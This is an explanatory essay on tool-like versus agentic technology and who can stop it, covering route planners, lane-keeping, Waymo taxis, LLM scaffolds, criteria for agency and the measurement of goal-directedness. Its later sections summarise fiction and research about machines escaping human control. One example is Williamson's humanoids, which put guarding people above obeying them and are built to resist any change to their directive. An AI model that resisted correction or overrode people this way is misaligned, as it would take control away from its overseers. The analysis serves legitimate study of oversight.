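# Agentic and tool-like technology, and the question of human control

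## Technology that waits and technology that acts

Technologies differ in how much a person has to do after starting to use them. The effects of tool-like technology depend on how a person directs it at the time of use. A hammer, for example, does nothing until somebody swings it, and where it lands depends on the swing. Agentic technology selects and carries out actions towards a result without a person directing each step, as a driverless car does once somebody has set it going.

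Whether a technology waits or acts affects who can correct a mistake and who answers for it. The difference matters more in practice now that companies have begun to sell AI agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes these as AI systems that pursue goals by acting, whereas earlier systems only answered, prepared information or asked permission at each step. Philosophers and computer scientists have stricter definitions of agency, but one everyday task is enough to show the difference.

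### One journey, five questions

Suppose a woman wants to get across a city. She can find her own way with a paper map or follow a route planner on her phone. She can drive a car with lane-keeping, which steers the car back when it drifts out of its lane. Or she can take a driverless taxi. The same five questions apply to each.

| | Paper map | Route planner | Car with lane-keeping | Driverless taxi |
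|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process? | The traveller | The traveller | The driver starts the trip; the device starts each correction | The rider |
| Who chooses the goal? | The traveller | The traveller | The driver chooses the destination; the designers chose "stay in the lane" | The rider, within limits that the company sets |
| Who chooses the means? | The traveller | The software proposes routes; the traveller picks one | The driver, except for the size and timing of each correction | The software |
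| Who carries them out? | The traveller | The traveller | The driver, with brief help from the device | The car |
| Who can stop it? | The traveller | The traveller | The driver | The rider by request, the company, and police with the company's help |

A paper map is a clear example of a tool. Its makers chose which roads to print before anyone set out, and the traveller makes every decision after that.

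A route planner makes part of the decision about how to reach a destination. According to Google's instructions for Maps, the user searches for a place, chooses a mode of transport, taps a grey line if she prefers an alternative route, and taps Start. She can end the navigation by tapping Close. But the software draws up the routes, using live traffic to find what Google calls the "best route", so she makes the final choice among options that she did not assemble and cannot easily check. She still does all the travelling, which is why Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his example of "tool AI", as recorded on the online forum LessWrong.

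The example is becoming outdated. ケータイ Watch's *Geminiを活用、Google マップで「帰り道に寄れるお店でコーヒー注文」が可能に* (2026), a Japanese news report from August, describes a new Maps feature for ordering coffee from a shop on the way home. Two accounts of a further update in November describe it differently. Khorasani's *New Ask Maps features to help with holiday travel and prep* (2026), written for Google, presents it as a way to "find local appointments", while Steele's *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking* (2026) says the app books them. The difference matters because software that books an appointment acts on the user's behalf, while software that only finds one leaves her to make it.

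Lane-keeping raises a different difficulty because it acts unasked. According to NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a guide from the United States road-safety regulator, the device uses sensor data to determine whether the car is about to leave its lane unintentionally. If so, it corrects the steering, brakes or accelerates one or more wheels, or does both. SAE International's *J3048_202402 Driver-Vehicle Interface Considerations for Lane Keeping Assistance Systems* (2024) describes the device as intervening when the driver has not signalled a lane change or has not begun to steer back. The driver may not even have chosen to have it running, since European Union law requires cars and vans to have an emergency version that is on each time the vehicle starts. The law also requires that the driver be able to override it, and lets her switch it off through a deliberate sequence of actions.

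Standards bodies disagree on how to classify lane-keeping assistance. SAE International, an engineers' association, publishes the usual scale of driving automation, which runs from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) leaves lane-keeping assistance off the scale, on the grounds that a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. NHTSA's guide lists it under continuous assistance, although the guide also distinguishes it from lane centering, which steers all the time.

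The SAE standard assigns levels by the role that the design gives each party, regardless of what that party then does. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control holds the speed still has the role of driver under the standard. Similarly, under United Nations rules on driver control assistance, the driver remains responsible for control while the system is in use. With other technologies too, an answer to "who can stop it?" may therefore describe only an assigned role, not whether anybody is paying attention.

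The driverless taxi takes over the most from its user. In a car run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, the rider taps Start ride and may adjust the seat, the windows and the music. All other controls are off-limits, according to Waymo's *In-car features*. The rider still chooses the destination, and Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's utilities regulator, explains that she can change it during the trip. Engineers divide the work in the same way. SAE International (2016) excludes decisions about "whether, when and where to travel" from the driving task, so a car can perform the whole task without choosing where to go.

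A street address states only part of a passenger's goal, though, and whoever fills in the rest chooses some of that goal. Baum and colleagues repeat an example from the philosopher Mecacci, in which a self-driving car slows, merges and yields correctly at every moment but still fails the passenger, who planned to get home safely rather than quickly.

A driver can override lane-keeping by turning the wheel, but several parties share the power to stop a Waymo taxi. If the rider taps Pull over, the car's software chooses a safe place to stop. Waymo's staff can also end a trip. Benzinga's *Waymo's Solution After Cutting A Ride Short?* relays a customer's account that his ride ended early because the company had learned of "planned protest activity"; support staff suggested that he try Uber or Lyft. Police officers can drive the car by hand once Waymo authorises it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts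 spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an officer who needed about 30 seconds to get into the front seat of one car, and nearly a minute, in contact with Waymo, to switch off the self-driving system and move the car into a parking garage.

Waymo also employs people who advise its cars remotely, whereas a route planner advises a person, who can accept or ignore what it suggests. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the car requests information, and a person replies with advice that the driving system uses or rejects. In February 2026, about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and they do not watch the cars continuously. According to Waymo's filing, specialist staff can move a car remotely only in very limited circumstances, such as clearing a freeway lane, and then slowly and over a very short distance.

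These answers do not put the four technologies in a single order. Lane-keeping acts without a request, while a taxi waits for the rider's tap, so lane-keeping is closer to an agent in how it starts. The taxi is much closer to an agent in how it chooses the means, carries out the task and stops. "Tool" and "agent" are the ends of several scales, and one device can sit at a different point on each and move along them. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. On some of those miles, the car is on its way to a customer who has ordered a ride. On the rest, the company and its software presumably supply the goal as well as the means.

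### Two meanings of redundancy

The taxi also shows why "redundant" is a misleading word for a person who works alongside a machine. To an engineer, a redundant part is a spare that takes over when another part fails, and a person in that position is a human as backup. Waymo runs some of its cars this way, with a trained driver at the wheel. When the car meets conditions outside its limits, the system alerts the driver, who may take over to continue the trip. The driver may also take over at any other time. Senator Markey's office, which investigated remote assistance at seven American companies, calls this arrangement "a human backup behind the wheel" and argues that a car without one needs far more rigorous safeguards for its remote staff.

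In the economic sense, a worker is redundant when their work no longer adds anything, as with the driver in a driverless taxi. Waymo's cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, by Hubbard's figures. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service operates in 14 cities. Waymo justifies removing the driver with its own crash data, which show fewer injury crashes than human benchmarks would predict.

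That comparison sets the software against ordinary human drivers. To show that a driver is surplus in the strict sense, one would have to compare the software alone with the software plus an attentive person at the wheel, which is a harder test to pass. People can also be surplus in one job and serve as backup in another. For example, the same company that runs cars with no one in the driver's seat keeps remote staff on duty around the clock. Calling a person redundant without explanation could therefore mean either that safety depends on her or that it does not.

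### One language model, two kinds of use

Engineers built Waymo's software to drive. Much of the current dispute over tools and agents concerns more general AI systems, which are much easier to turn from tools into agents.

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. The network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. In training, a program gives the network a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. The program then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. After training on enough text, a model given "The fastest way across the city is by" will rate "train" as likely and "spoon" as very unlikely. To produce a reply, software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these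 steps until the reply ends.

Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model makes many attempts at a task, and people or another program give each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the numbers in the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers can base the reward on a single reply, such as whether a human rater preferred it to another. They can also base it on the outcome of a long series of steps, such as whether code the model wrote passes its tests. In that case, developers specify what counts as success but not how to achieve it, so the training process determines much of how the model does so.

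By itself, a language model turns text into more text. Whether anything else happens depends on the software around it. A chatbot's software displays the text to a person. If the woman who needs to cross the city asks for the best way, she reads "take the train, then walk ten minutes", and it is up to her to act on it, as it was with the map.

An agent needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model memory, access to other programs and a loop to run in. The scaffold sends the model her request together with a list of permitted actions, such as checking the traffic, reading her calendar or ordering a taxi. The model's output names one of these actions. The scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This time the output may be an order for a taxi, which the scaffold places. The loop continues until the output marks the task as finished or the run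 reaches a limit set by the operator. Developers often train models with such loops in mind, but the chatbot and the agent can run on exactly the same model.

Small changes to the scaffold shift the answers to the five questions. If the system needs the woman's approval for each order, she still decides what happens, but if it has standing permission to order, she decides only what she wants. The first arrangement looks safer but is hard to sustain when there are many actions to approve. Baum and colleagues imagine a "Secretary Agent" that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour, drafting replies, scheduling meetings and declining requests. If the leader reviewed every action, she would lose the time she had hoped to save by delegating, but if she looked only at the overall pattern, she could miss a single message that broke a confidence.

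Three questions follow. How can an observer tell tool-like from agentic technology, when the same device can seem tool-like by one test and agentic by another, and an update can change the results? How does each kind affect human control, and especially the person who is kept as a backup or is no longer needed? And can AI much more powerful than a route planner remain a tool, when a few lines of surrounding software can let it act?

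## How to tell whether a technology acts on its own

Philosophers and computer scientists have no agreed test for whether something acts on its own. Some look at how well assuming a system has goals predicts its behaviour, others at whether it adjusts when its actions begin to have different effects. Another approach is to score several abilities separately. Some writers hold that only something with a human-like capacity for reflection can be an agent. These criteria mostly give the same results for stones and people, but different results for thermostats, landmines and route planners.

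### Predicting behaviour from goals

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher, distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. The first is to work from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, and the second is to assume that it will do what its designers built it to do. The third, which he called the intentional stance, is to treat the system "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, and to expect it to do what such an agent would do. People who play against a chess program take this stance when they expect it to capture an undefended queen because that helps it to win, even though they cannot follow its calculations. On this view, a system is an agent if treating it this way gives good predictions of its behavior, regardless of how it works inside.

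*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions of three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of its network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

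Orseau and colleagues then turn "predicts well" into a calculation in which an observer compares two hypotheses. The device hypothesis is that the system maps inputs to outputs by some rule, and the agent hypothesis is that it does whatever best serves some goal, with occasional mistakes. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every move, and the observer multiplies these to get the probability of the whole sequence. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to shift belief towards whichever hypothesis made the sequence more probable.

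Suppose a small robot makes five moves on a grid. Each move has a probability of 0.9 if the robot's goal is to reach a red balloon, and 0.25 if it picks one of four directions at random.

- Agent: 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59
- Device: 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.00098
- Ratio: about 600 to 1 in favour of "agent"

An observer who began with no preference between the hypotheses should now be 99.8% sure that the robot is an agent.

But random movement is a weak alternative. Suppose the observer also considers a device that goes straight until it meets a wall and then turns right, and that this rule also gives each of the five moves a probability of 0.9. If the observer splits the device hypothesis equally between the two devices, its probability for the sequence rises to about 0.3, and the evidence favors the agent by only 2:1 instead of 600:1. If the wall rule predicts every move with certainty, the evidence favors the agent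 by only 1.2:1 after five moves, and after seven it favors the device.

Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid containing four coloured balloons, then compared two explanations of its path, that it was an agent pursuing a goal or a device following a reactive rule. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by roughly 900 to 1. When it turned at each wall, a simple reactive rule explained the path far better, though an onlooker might have said that the triangle wanted to avoid walls. The result also depended on which goals an agent was allowed to have. When the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned away to the green one, the device explanation fitted better if agents had to keep a single goal, but the agent explanation fitted better if they could switch goals.

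The most general class of devices contains every rule that a computer can follow, with more weight given to shorter programs. This class includes programs that imitate agents, so the evidence can never favour the agent hypothesis by more than a fixed factor, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. They then find that this may favour agents too much, because the calculation doesn't penalise them for planning, and propose a penalty on agents to compensate. They call their definition "relative" because the probability that a system is an agent depends on the observer's list of rules and goals.

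### Changing what actions lead to

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water effectively, but not because that is its aim. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue that watching behaviour is not enough to identify an agent. The paper defines an agent as something that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions came to have different effects. The rock does not meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit does, because it would set them differently if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

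Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way otherwise. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3. Now an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. Heading left now gets the cheese with probability 0.7, so a mouse that is after cheese starts heading left. A clockwork mouse that always rolls right would have done just as well before the change, but it would keep rolling right afterward.

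Kenton and colleagues point out that their criterion also works when a system has only two or three possible behaviours, which leaves little for a method like Orseau and colleagues' to compress. Its results can be surprising. If somebody replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so by this criterion the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same is true of most programs trained by reward. Their policy is frozen once training ends and no longer adapts, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Language models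 are harder to classify, because a user can describe a changed situation to them in words and may get a different choice without retraining.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this criterion under the name "functional agency", and notes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour do. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the procedure gives a yes or no where a degree would be more fitting, and that it is theoretical rather than practical. They also object that it can give different answers for essentially the same causal model, depending on whether the modeller draws the rules of behaviour as separate variables. They return to prediction instead, and count a decision as goal-directed to the extent that one can predict it by assuming that it optimises a particular goal.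 Random choices score lowest, and choices that are uniquely the best for that goal score highest.

### Scoring several abilities

Policymakers usually want to know how dangerous a system is rather than whether the word "agent" fits. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency with this in mind into three "pillars", each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system and the channels through which it can change the world.
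- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, other things being equal.
- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge, remember it and reason with it.

A system is agentic if it is intelligent, pursues goals, and has affordances, meaning ways to act on the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs all three to escape human control in a dangerous way, so removing any one would prevent most such risks. They propose an AI that only estimates probabilities, which would not pursue goals and would have restricted affordances.

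A system is goal-directed in this sense only if it prefers some outcomes to others. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs, and whose training rewards only accurate probabilities, does not qualify because it has no preference between the two answers. It would have one if its developers counted errors about cats twice as heavily. Bengio and colleagues hold that a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text has no goal, but that training by reward usually gives it one. Even without that training, a scaffold can supply a goal by writing it into the text that the model continues, so a product can be goal-directed even if the model it is built on is not.

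Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the power to affect surroundings, and it depends both on how much the system can change and on whether it works in a simulation, through people or directly on physical things. Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim to goals that the system generates for itself. Generality is the range of tasks that it can handle. They score four systems, two of them language models that are now several generations old:

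| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car scores much higher than the chatbot on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, and a single score would hide that difference. Something that has no goal or cannot affect its surroundings is not an agent, whatever its other scores. Intelligence has no separate column, although goal complexity and generality both depend on it.

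Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning and doing all this without outside control. They count even very simple systems as agents. A sponge larva has no real nervous system, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn a map of a room and switch itself on when dust builds up. Unlike a grain of sand in a current, the larva and the vacuum cleaner use information and energy to get something done, even if all three trace similar paths.

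### Requiring forethought and self-reflection

Other writers think all these criteria are too easy to meet. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, responds to the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent rather than a tool. She argues that being an agent means acting with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness (regulating one's own conduct) and self-reflexivity (examining one's own thoughts and motives). In her view, machines currently have none of these, so AI is an advanced tool that should stay under human control. She also worries that calling a machine an agent or a collaborator gives it a standing that belongs to people and draws attention away from those who design and control it.

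The word "currently" makes this claim partly empirical, and the claim is weakest on forethought. AI systems now make plans with many steps and revise them when a step fails. A defender of the humanist view can reply that a system can produce a plan without intending anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) supports this reply by arguing that even if a model's words refer to things in the world because that is their function, it does not follow that the model uses them intentionally. The overview also finds no strong evidence that language models have the kinds of agency people ascribe to them.

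Some strict standards do not require human abilities. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a biological theory in which a system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures that keep it going, and an agent if it adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what will happen. A bacterium might plausibly meet this standard because it repairs itself, but fail Margaryan's because it does not examine its motives.

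Self-reflection is a reasonable requirement for moral responsibility, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a machine needs watching. A driverless car can choose its own way through traffic without examining its motives, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave human-like mental states out of their account. People disagree about whether AI is "really" an agent partly because some want to know whom to blame and others want to predict what will happen.

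### Five hard cases

In the table below, the thermostat switches a heater on and off, and the landmine explodes under enough weight. The route planner displays routes, and a person drives. The chess program learned by playing, and the company sells goods for profit.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Landmine | Route planner | Chess program | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Borderline | No | Yes, in choosing routes | Yes | Yes |
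| Agent or device | About even | Device | Agent, if the rival devices are simple | Agent, if the rival devices are simple | Agent, if profit is on the list of goals |
| Would adapt | Not alone; yes with its designers | Not alone; yes with the army that lays it | Depends on what counts as its action | Not once training ends; yes with its training | Yes |
| Three pillars | A trace of each | One lethal affordance, nothing else | Prefers fast routes; narrow intelligence; can only advise | Clear goal; narrow intelligence; can only make moves | All three |
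| Four-part profile | One task, minimal goal, small physical effect | Runs unattended, severe physical effect, no goal: not an agent | One kind of task, simple goal, acts through a driver | Close to AlphaGo's | High on all four |
| Forethought and self-reflection | No | No | No | No | Only through its members |

Some of these verdicts, on thermostats, game-playing programs and a firm, come from the papers that proposed the criteria. The rest apply a definition to a case that its paper does not discuss, and a reader could dispute several of them.

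The disagreement over the thermostat is mostly about what counts as part of it. The plastic box alone looks like a switch, but the box and its engineers together look like a system that keeps rooms warm on purpose. The four-part profile also gives an odd result for thermostats, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign an efficacy of 3 to a small effect on the physical world. A thermostat would therefore score as high on efficacy as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and higher than AlphaGo. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say the weights for different environments may need adjusting.

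A landmine fails nearly every test. Its trigger is a better guide to when it will explode than the idea that it wants to kill soldiers, since it will explode just as readily under a farmer or a cow. The closest example in Chai and Railton is the motion-sensitive light switch, which has a fixed response to a stimulus and very little agency. But the mine is not tool-like either, because nobody directs it once it is in the ground. It has autonomy without agency, so a rule that covered only agents would exclude it, even though it is the most dangerous of the four machines in the table.

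Whether a route planner adapts depends on what counts as its action. If the action is choosing a route, the planner adapts, since it picks another one when a road closes. It may not adapt if the action is showing a route to a driver, because a simple planner would keep displaying the fastest route even if drivers started doing the opposite of what they saw. Even the change of route is arguably not adaptation, because the planner is applying the same fixed rule to new traffic data. A short program for finding the quickest path is also a device, so an observer who includes such programs among the competing explanations loses most of the evidence that the planner is an agent.

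The chess program has the clearest goal of the four machines, yet it fails the adaptation test if its network is frozen. If the rules changed so that checkmate lost the game, it would still deliver checkmate. A program that looks ahead using an explicit list of rules would play differently as soon as somebody edited the list. Two programs of equal strength could therefore get different verdicts because of how they work inside. Neither is a threat to anyone because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a chess program can only move pieces.

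A company easily passes every behavioural test for agency. It fails only if forethought and self-reflection must belong to a single mind, because its directors and staff do the deliberating. Chai and Railton allow that an organised group may consist of agents and also be capable of agency itself. Anyone who accepts this about companies can hardly rule out agency in machines merely because no single part of a machine understands the whole.

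### Whether everything has a goal

All the criteria except the humanist one face the objection that a determined observer can find a goal in anything. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a rock whose goal is to roll downhill and a broken thermostat whose goal is to set the temperature to 20 degrees whatever happens. The objection can also be made mathematically. If every outcome is worth zero to a system, everything it could do is equally good, so any behaviour perfectly pursues that "goal". Behaviour alone can never show which goal a system has, or whether it has one.

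Abel and colleagues extend the argument to each of the four conditions in a standard definition of agency. An agent needs a boundary, but the boundary around a person holding a stick can include the stick or leave it out. It must be the source of its own actions, but whether it is depends on which causes the observer includes. It must have a meaningful goal, which requires a principle for excluding goals like the rock's. It must also adapt, but a fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs may or may not count as adaptive. They conclude that agency is always relative to a frame, which is a set of arbitrary choices about how to apply these conditions.

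One reply is that we should attribute a goal to something only when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Saying that a rock wants to roll downhill adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity. Dennett gives this reply, and Orseau and colleagues put it in mathematical form. Abel and colleagues accept usefulness as a sensible way to choose a frame, but say it doesn't remove the need for one, because what is useful depends on who is predicting and what else they know. A physicist with unlimited time could predict the chess program's moves from its physical workings, and would gain little from assuming that it wants to win.

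A stronger reply is to intervene by putting obstacles in the system's way. A rock rolling towards a valley stops in the first hollow it meets, while a hiker heading for the same valley climbs out and carries on. The strength of this test, which Kenton and colleagues propose, is that it distinguishes the two without relying on what the observer finds convenient. They grant, however, that its result depends on which variables the modeller includes.

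In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such repair will make goal-directedness an objective quantity. They imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. They then replace the mouse with a stone, which cannot move and so does as well as a stone can. They think these puzzles are technical and fixable, but see a harder problem in deciding how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its run is consistent with all three. Further experiments can distinguish between some of these descriptions, but there are always finer ones. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system, not a property the system has by itself.

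Agency can depend on the frame of reference without being a matter of taste. Speed also depends on the frame, and two people who agree on the frame will agree on the speed. The reason for asking often determines which frame to use. A householder who wants a warmer room should treat the thermostat as a device and turn the dial. A regulator who wants every thermostat in the country to use less gas should treat the manufacturers as the agents, because they will respond to a new rule. The main danger is changing frames partway through an argument, for instance by calling an AI system a mere device when discussing what it might do and an agent when discussing who is to blame.

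### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Researchers have begun to measure goal-directedness in language models, and have had to separate not trying from not being able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as the propensity to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Their score compares three levels of performance:

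Goal-directedness = (actual − random) ÷ (best possible with the model's abilities − random)

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement is inaccurate. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model is skilled enough at measuring to reach 17 centimetres with full effort, but reaches only 16. Its score is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5. A less skilled model that made full effort would score 1, even with a shorter tower. For the stone of Rajcic and Søgaard, the best possible result and the random one are the same, so the formula divides zero by zero and, it seems rightly, gives no score.

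Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately. They ran eight models in March and April 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities on the whole task. In a typical failure, a model measured a block carefully when that was the whole task, but took too few measurements when it was only the first step in building a tower. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Those models are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. If a model also failed to use its full abilities on the separate parts, the method would underestimate those abilities and give the model too high a score.

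*Push Your Agent* (2026), a more recent paper on longer tasks, measures whether an agent keeps working until it has verifiably reached a numerical target. It reports that even stronger commercial agents had difficulty with high targets. An agent can therefore be capable at each step and still stop before finishing the task, which shows a lack of goal-directedness.

All these tests rely on outward behaviour. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) calls this circular, because behaviour becomes both the definition of agency and the evidence for it, and very different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. The alternative is to examine those internal processes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour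 and the internal processes of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. The model had to cross a grid to a goal square, one move at a time, with the whole grid in view.

The model's moves became less accurate on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to a familiar layout. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer who saw only the moves might wonder whether the model had a second goal of collecting keys or had simply made mistakes.

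Arghal and colleagues then trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, along with plans several moves long. The model's actions broadly fitted these maps. Such evidence can help distinguish a system that has lost track of its goal from one that is pursuing a different one.

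Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical of probes. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that they could not use a probe on a network's stored numbers to identify which task it had learned. They argue that this is because many different arrangements of numbers can serve the same goal. But they examined the stored numbers of very simple networks, whereas Arghal and colleagues examined a language model's activity while it worked on a task, so the two results do not contradict each other.

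If the intentional stance suits language models, their beliefs and their desires should each help to predict what they do. So far the evidence is better for beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested models on screening for kidney disease, playing the bluffing game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments. The probabilities the models stated were fairly good measures of their beliefs, especially for the most capable models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), by contrast, reports a consistent gap between what a range of recent models prefer and what they would act to obtain. The researchers could not test the newest models because of cost, and they warn that goal-seeking could still appear in future models or in settings they did not cover.

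## Speculative accounts: self-acting machines, replicators and tools

A landmine is not an agent by most of the criteria above, yet nobody can call it back once it is in the ground. Deciding whether something is an agent therefore does not settle who can stop it, which was the last of the five questions about the journey across the city. Novelists, mathematicians and engineers wrote about that question long before they had machines to test. Their accounts cannot show how likely an outcome is, because the author chooses the ending. But they can describe a mechanism clearly enough for readers to check whether it would work, and one workable mechanism is enough to refute a general claim such as "people can always switch a machine off".

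### Machines that people cannot do without

An early mechanism of this kind comes from *Erewhon* (1872), a satire by the English novelist Samuel Butler. He had first tried out the idea in "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 newspaper article that he signed "Cellarius". In the novel, a professor's treatise called "The Book of the Machines" persuades the citizens of a fictional country to scrap everything invented in the previous 271 years.

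The professor's case rests on people's dependence on machines. If people lost every machine at once, including knives and clothes, and forgot how to make more, he thinks they would be extinct in six weeks. They have to feed and repair machines, and many already spend their whole lives doing so. Competition also keeps machines improving, because anyone who doesn't replace bad machines with good ones falls behind. In the professor's phrase, machines have "got man to do their struggling for them". He speculates that machines may one day become conscious, but this part of his argument requires only that owners look after their own interests. He answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce without people by saying that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee.

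A second Erewhonian writer replies that machines are extra limbs, and that a man with a spade has a longer forearm. The professor's examples support a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. People also depend on wheat, and nobody thinks wheat governs them. A society that depends on engines can still replace one engine with another, though it can no longer do without engines.

In *The Machine Stops*, the English novelist Forster (1909) asked what such dependence would do to people's abilities. His characters live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation at the press of a button. A manual, the Book of the Machine, lists which button to press in every contingency. The floors of the rooms lift up whatever people drop, but the gangway to an airship is too old for that. When a man drops his copy of the Book there, he feels the muscles of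 his arm to see how they failed him, and leaves the book where it fell. When a blind breaks on board and lets in the sun, the attendant can only offer the passenger another cabin, because "it was not her place to mend the blind".

The same habits later prove fatal. People complain to a committee about odd noises in the music, then get used to them. Beds stop appearing when people call for them. Eventually the committee admits that the Machine's repair apparatus itself needs repair. Forster writes that people served the Machine "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". Each technician has mastered one part of the instructions, but no one alive understands the whole, so nobody can make the repair.

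The Machine has no wish to harm anyone, and for most of the story each button does what it should. Each use is therefore tool-like, but nobody directs the system as a whole. Its users still have the right to repair it but no longer know how, so there is no human backup. The story's weak point is its assumption that everyone loses the skill together. A real society might keep a few people in training, as airlines do, though only measurement can show how well that works.

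### Servants that obey a rule

In the American writer Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines built to protect people end up controlling them. Black humanoid robots arrive in a small town and offer their services free. They follow one Prime Directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They cook, build and drive better than anyone in town, and they forbid whatever might hurt somebody, including most things that people do for themselves. They install doors that only a humanoid can open. The daughter of the main character, Underhill, gives up the violin because she will never play as well as they do. When people remain unhappy, the humanoids treat the unhappiness as a harm and remove it with drugs or brain surgery.

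The town no longer needs anyone's labor, and nobody is allowed to serve as a backup. The humanoids obey their directive, and whenever guarding people conflicts with obeying them, they put guarding first. The town has therefore lost two of the five decisions, the choice of means and the power to stop, because of the wording of a rule it did not write.

Sledge, the inventor, discovers the flaw himself but cannot replace the humanoids' directive with a better one, such as a rule to respect people's choices. He had seen earlier inventions turned into weapons, so he designed the humanoids to resist any human attempt to change their directive, including his own. The story works as a counterexample to the idea that a machine which reliably serves a good purpose needs no off switch. It is less convincing as a forecast, because it requires a single design to spread everywhere before anyone notices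 what life under it is like.

### Machines that outrun correction

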